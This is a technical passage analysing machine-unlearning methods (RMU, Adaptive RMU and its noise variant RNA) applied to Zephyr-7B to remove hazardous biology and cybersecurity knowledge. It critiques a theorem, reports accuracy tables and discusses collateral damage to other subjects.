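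The paper's explanation is that noise makes the model less sensitive to forget-tokens by blurring the boundary between activations that trigger the response and activations that don't. It supports this with a second theorem, which assumes that the RNA model's activations on harmless text equal those of the ordinary unlearned model plus independent noise. Write $g$ and $g'$ for the gradients of the loss without and with the forget-token. The probability that the forget-token no longer changes the loss in the same direction as before is then given as approximately

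$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g'\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right].$$

The derivation combines two independent sources of noise, whose variances add, so the expression in round brackets should be $\sqrt{1 + \|g'\|^2/\|g\|^2}$. When $\eta = \nu$ and the gradients have equal length, this correction lowers the probability from 0.35 to 0.30.

A more serious problem is that the probability in either version stays below one half, however much noise training adds, yet the paper introduces the result as holding "with high probability". One half is just the chance that overwhelming random noise reverses the sign of a quantity. The theorem also treats the noise as present when the model answers, although it exists only during training.

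The squared loss gives a different picture. Because $\delta$ has mean zero and is independent of the model's current activations,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_{\text{updated}} - h_{\text{frozen}} - \delta\big\|^2 = \big\|h_{\text{updated}} - h_{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2 + \nu d.$$

The last term is constant, so for RMU the noise doesn't change which model has the lowest expected loss. The same calculation explains why redrawing the steering vector at every step teaches a model almost nothing. Adding noise to a model's inputs can teach it to tolerate disturbances, but here the noise is in the targets. RNA must therefore help by changing the course of training over its 500 steps.

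RNA also can't help by making the later layers more tolerant, because RMU doesn't train them. Given the same activations at layer 7, layers 8 to 31 of Zephyr-7B produce the same output with or without RNA. If accuracy on the altered questions improves, layers 5 to 7 must be producing something less harmful in response to the planted term, probably by adding less of the vector. This is good evidence that the harm comes from how the trained layers respond to the term rather than from a general fragility in the later layers.

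Noisy targets might have this effect because of the optimiser. The perturbation study trains with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. RMU's best setting was $\nu = 0.03$, which gives $\delta$ a typical length of $\sqrt{0.03 \times 4096} \approx 11$ if $\nu$ is a variance, as the formula implies, or about 1.9 if the code treats it as a standard deviation. The retain weight of 1,200 multiplies this noise, which produces large random gradients for every neuron that fires on Wikitext. Adam then takes smaller steps toward $c\,u$ for those neurons. Neurons that stay silent on Wikitext aren't affected, so they would contribute a greater share of the vector.

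That would make the response weaker and more selective, which fits the slight rise in WMDP scores. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it could easily be checked by measuring the length of the vector at the planted term in models trained with and without noise. Ordinary regularisation gives part of the same benefit in RMU. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, raised accuracy on the altered questions to 49.7%, and dropout, which randomly sets some entries to zero, raised it to 49.4%. In Adaptive RMU, both lowered accuracy, so RNA probably does more than weaken training in general.

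For RMU, the improvement doesn't extend to other forget-tokens. The table gives accuracy on MMLU questions with the typical phrases from the earlier test.

| Planted phrase | RMU | RMU with RNA | RSV | RSV with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| 4 tokens | 48.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 54.2 |
| 8 tokens | 44.6 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 16 tokens | 41.8 | 41.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 |

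RNA makes RMU slightly worse in every row. The researchers tried ten noise levels and reported the best, so RMU's five-point gain with "SARS-CoV-2" may be partly due to that choice. RSV's gains are more convincing for short phrases but nearly disappear at sixteen tokens. A phrase that long gives so much evidence of a hazardous subject that even a weakened response may do the full damage.

### Subjects that share their vocabulary

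If the model partly relies on words, RMU should do more collateral damage when the forgotten subject uses everyday vocabulary. Besides economics, Dang and colleagues tried to remove law and physics from Zephyr-7B with Adaptive RMU, again with Wikitext as the retain set. These are some of the results for the three subjects:

| Edited layer | Economics | Law | Physics | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
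| None (original model) | 58.0 | 55.6 | 38.5 | 58.9 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| 11 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 35.2 |
| 19 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |

After the edit at layer 7, the model lost its advantage over guessing in all three subjects, but it also lost more than half of that advantage in the other subjects. When the same method removed knowledge of biology and cybersecurity at the same layer, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only to 55.0%. Eight of the 29 edits brought scores in all three subjects below 30%. Among those eight, the edit at layer 6 had the highest score on the other subjects, 45.2%.

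Shared vocabulary is a plausible cause. Words such as "price", "state" and "force" are important in economics, law and physics, but they also appear in questions about history, politics and engineering. Virus names are much rarer outside their field. Style may matter as well, since a model could learn to react to textbook prose, which is more like many MMLU questions than like Wikipedia. The edit at layer 19 removed most of the model's small advantage in physics and hardly affected the other subjects, so selective removal may be possible. But this result comes from one run, and the edit left economics and law almost intact.

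### Retain texts from the same field

The obvious remedy is to include harmless texts from the same field in training, so that the model's behavior on general biology and ordinary code doesn't change. Dang and colleagues tried this by replacing Wikitext with WMDP's retain sets. The biology retain set consists of general biology papers, excluding those in the forget set and those that match keywords from the test questions. The cybersecurity retain and forget sets both come from GitHub, but from searches with different keywords.

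| Edited layer | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |

Adaptive RMU now barely worked. At 26 of the 29 layers, editing left biology accuracy within two points of the original. At layers 6 and 10, the model forgot the biology, but its MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%, so it had lost nearly all its other knowledge too.

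The leak model from the layer experiments explains the first result. If the neurons that respond to dangerous biology respond half as strongly to harmless biology, then $\lambda = 0.5$, and with a retain weight of 1,200 the model produces only $1/(1 + 1200 \times 0.25) \approx 0.3\%$ of the target vector. The retain loss now suppresses the response that made forgetting possible with Wikitext.

A likely reason for the collapse at layers 6 and 10 is that the new retain sets don't protect anything outside biology and computing. The model only has to distinguish dangerous biology from other biology. Neurons that fire on many kinds of text, but happen not to fire on these retain texts, can write the vector without penalty, and it would then appear in questions about law or history. Wikitext, by contrast, protected general text but not ordinary virology. Combining both kinds of retain text would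 protect more questions but leave even fewer neurons that could write the vector.

Dang and colleagues measured word overlap between 1,000 retain documents and 1,000 forget documents to show how hard the two sets are to separate. They calculated the share of single words (unigrams) in a retain document that also occur in a forget document, then averaged this share over documents. They did the same for pairs of adjacent words (bigrams).

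| Subject | Unigram overlap | Bigram overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 27.5% | 12.3% |

They describe this overlap as high, but any two English texts share words such as "of" and "the", and without figures for Wikitext we can't tell how much of the overlap is due to the shared field. The figures also don't predict which subject is harder to remove. Cybersecurity has the greater overlap, yet with the edit at layer 7 the model lost more than half its advantage in cybersecurity and almost none in biology. Counting shared words treats "the" and "SARS-CoV-2" alike, whereas RMU depends on whether some neurons fire on the forget texts but not on the retain texts. Measuring that difference in firing before training would probably predict the damage to harmless questions better than word overlap does.
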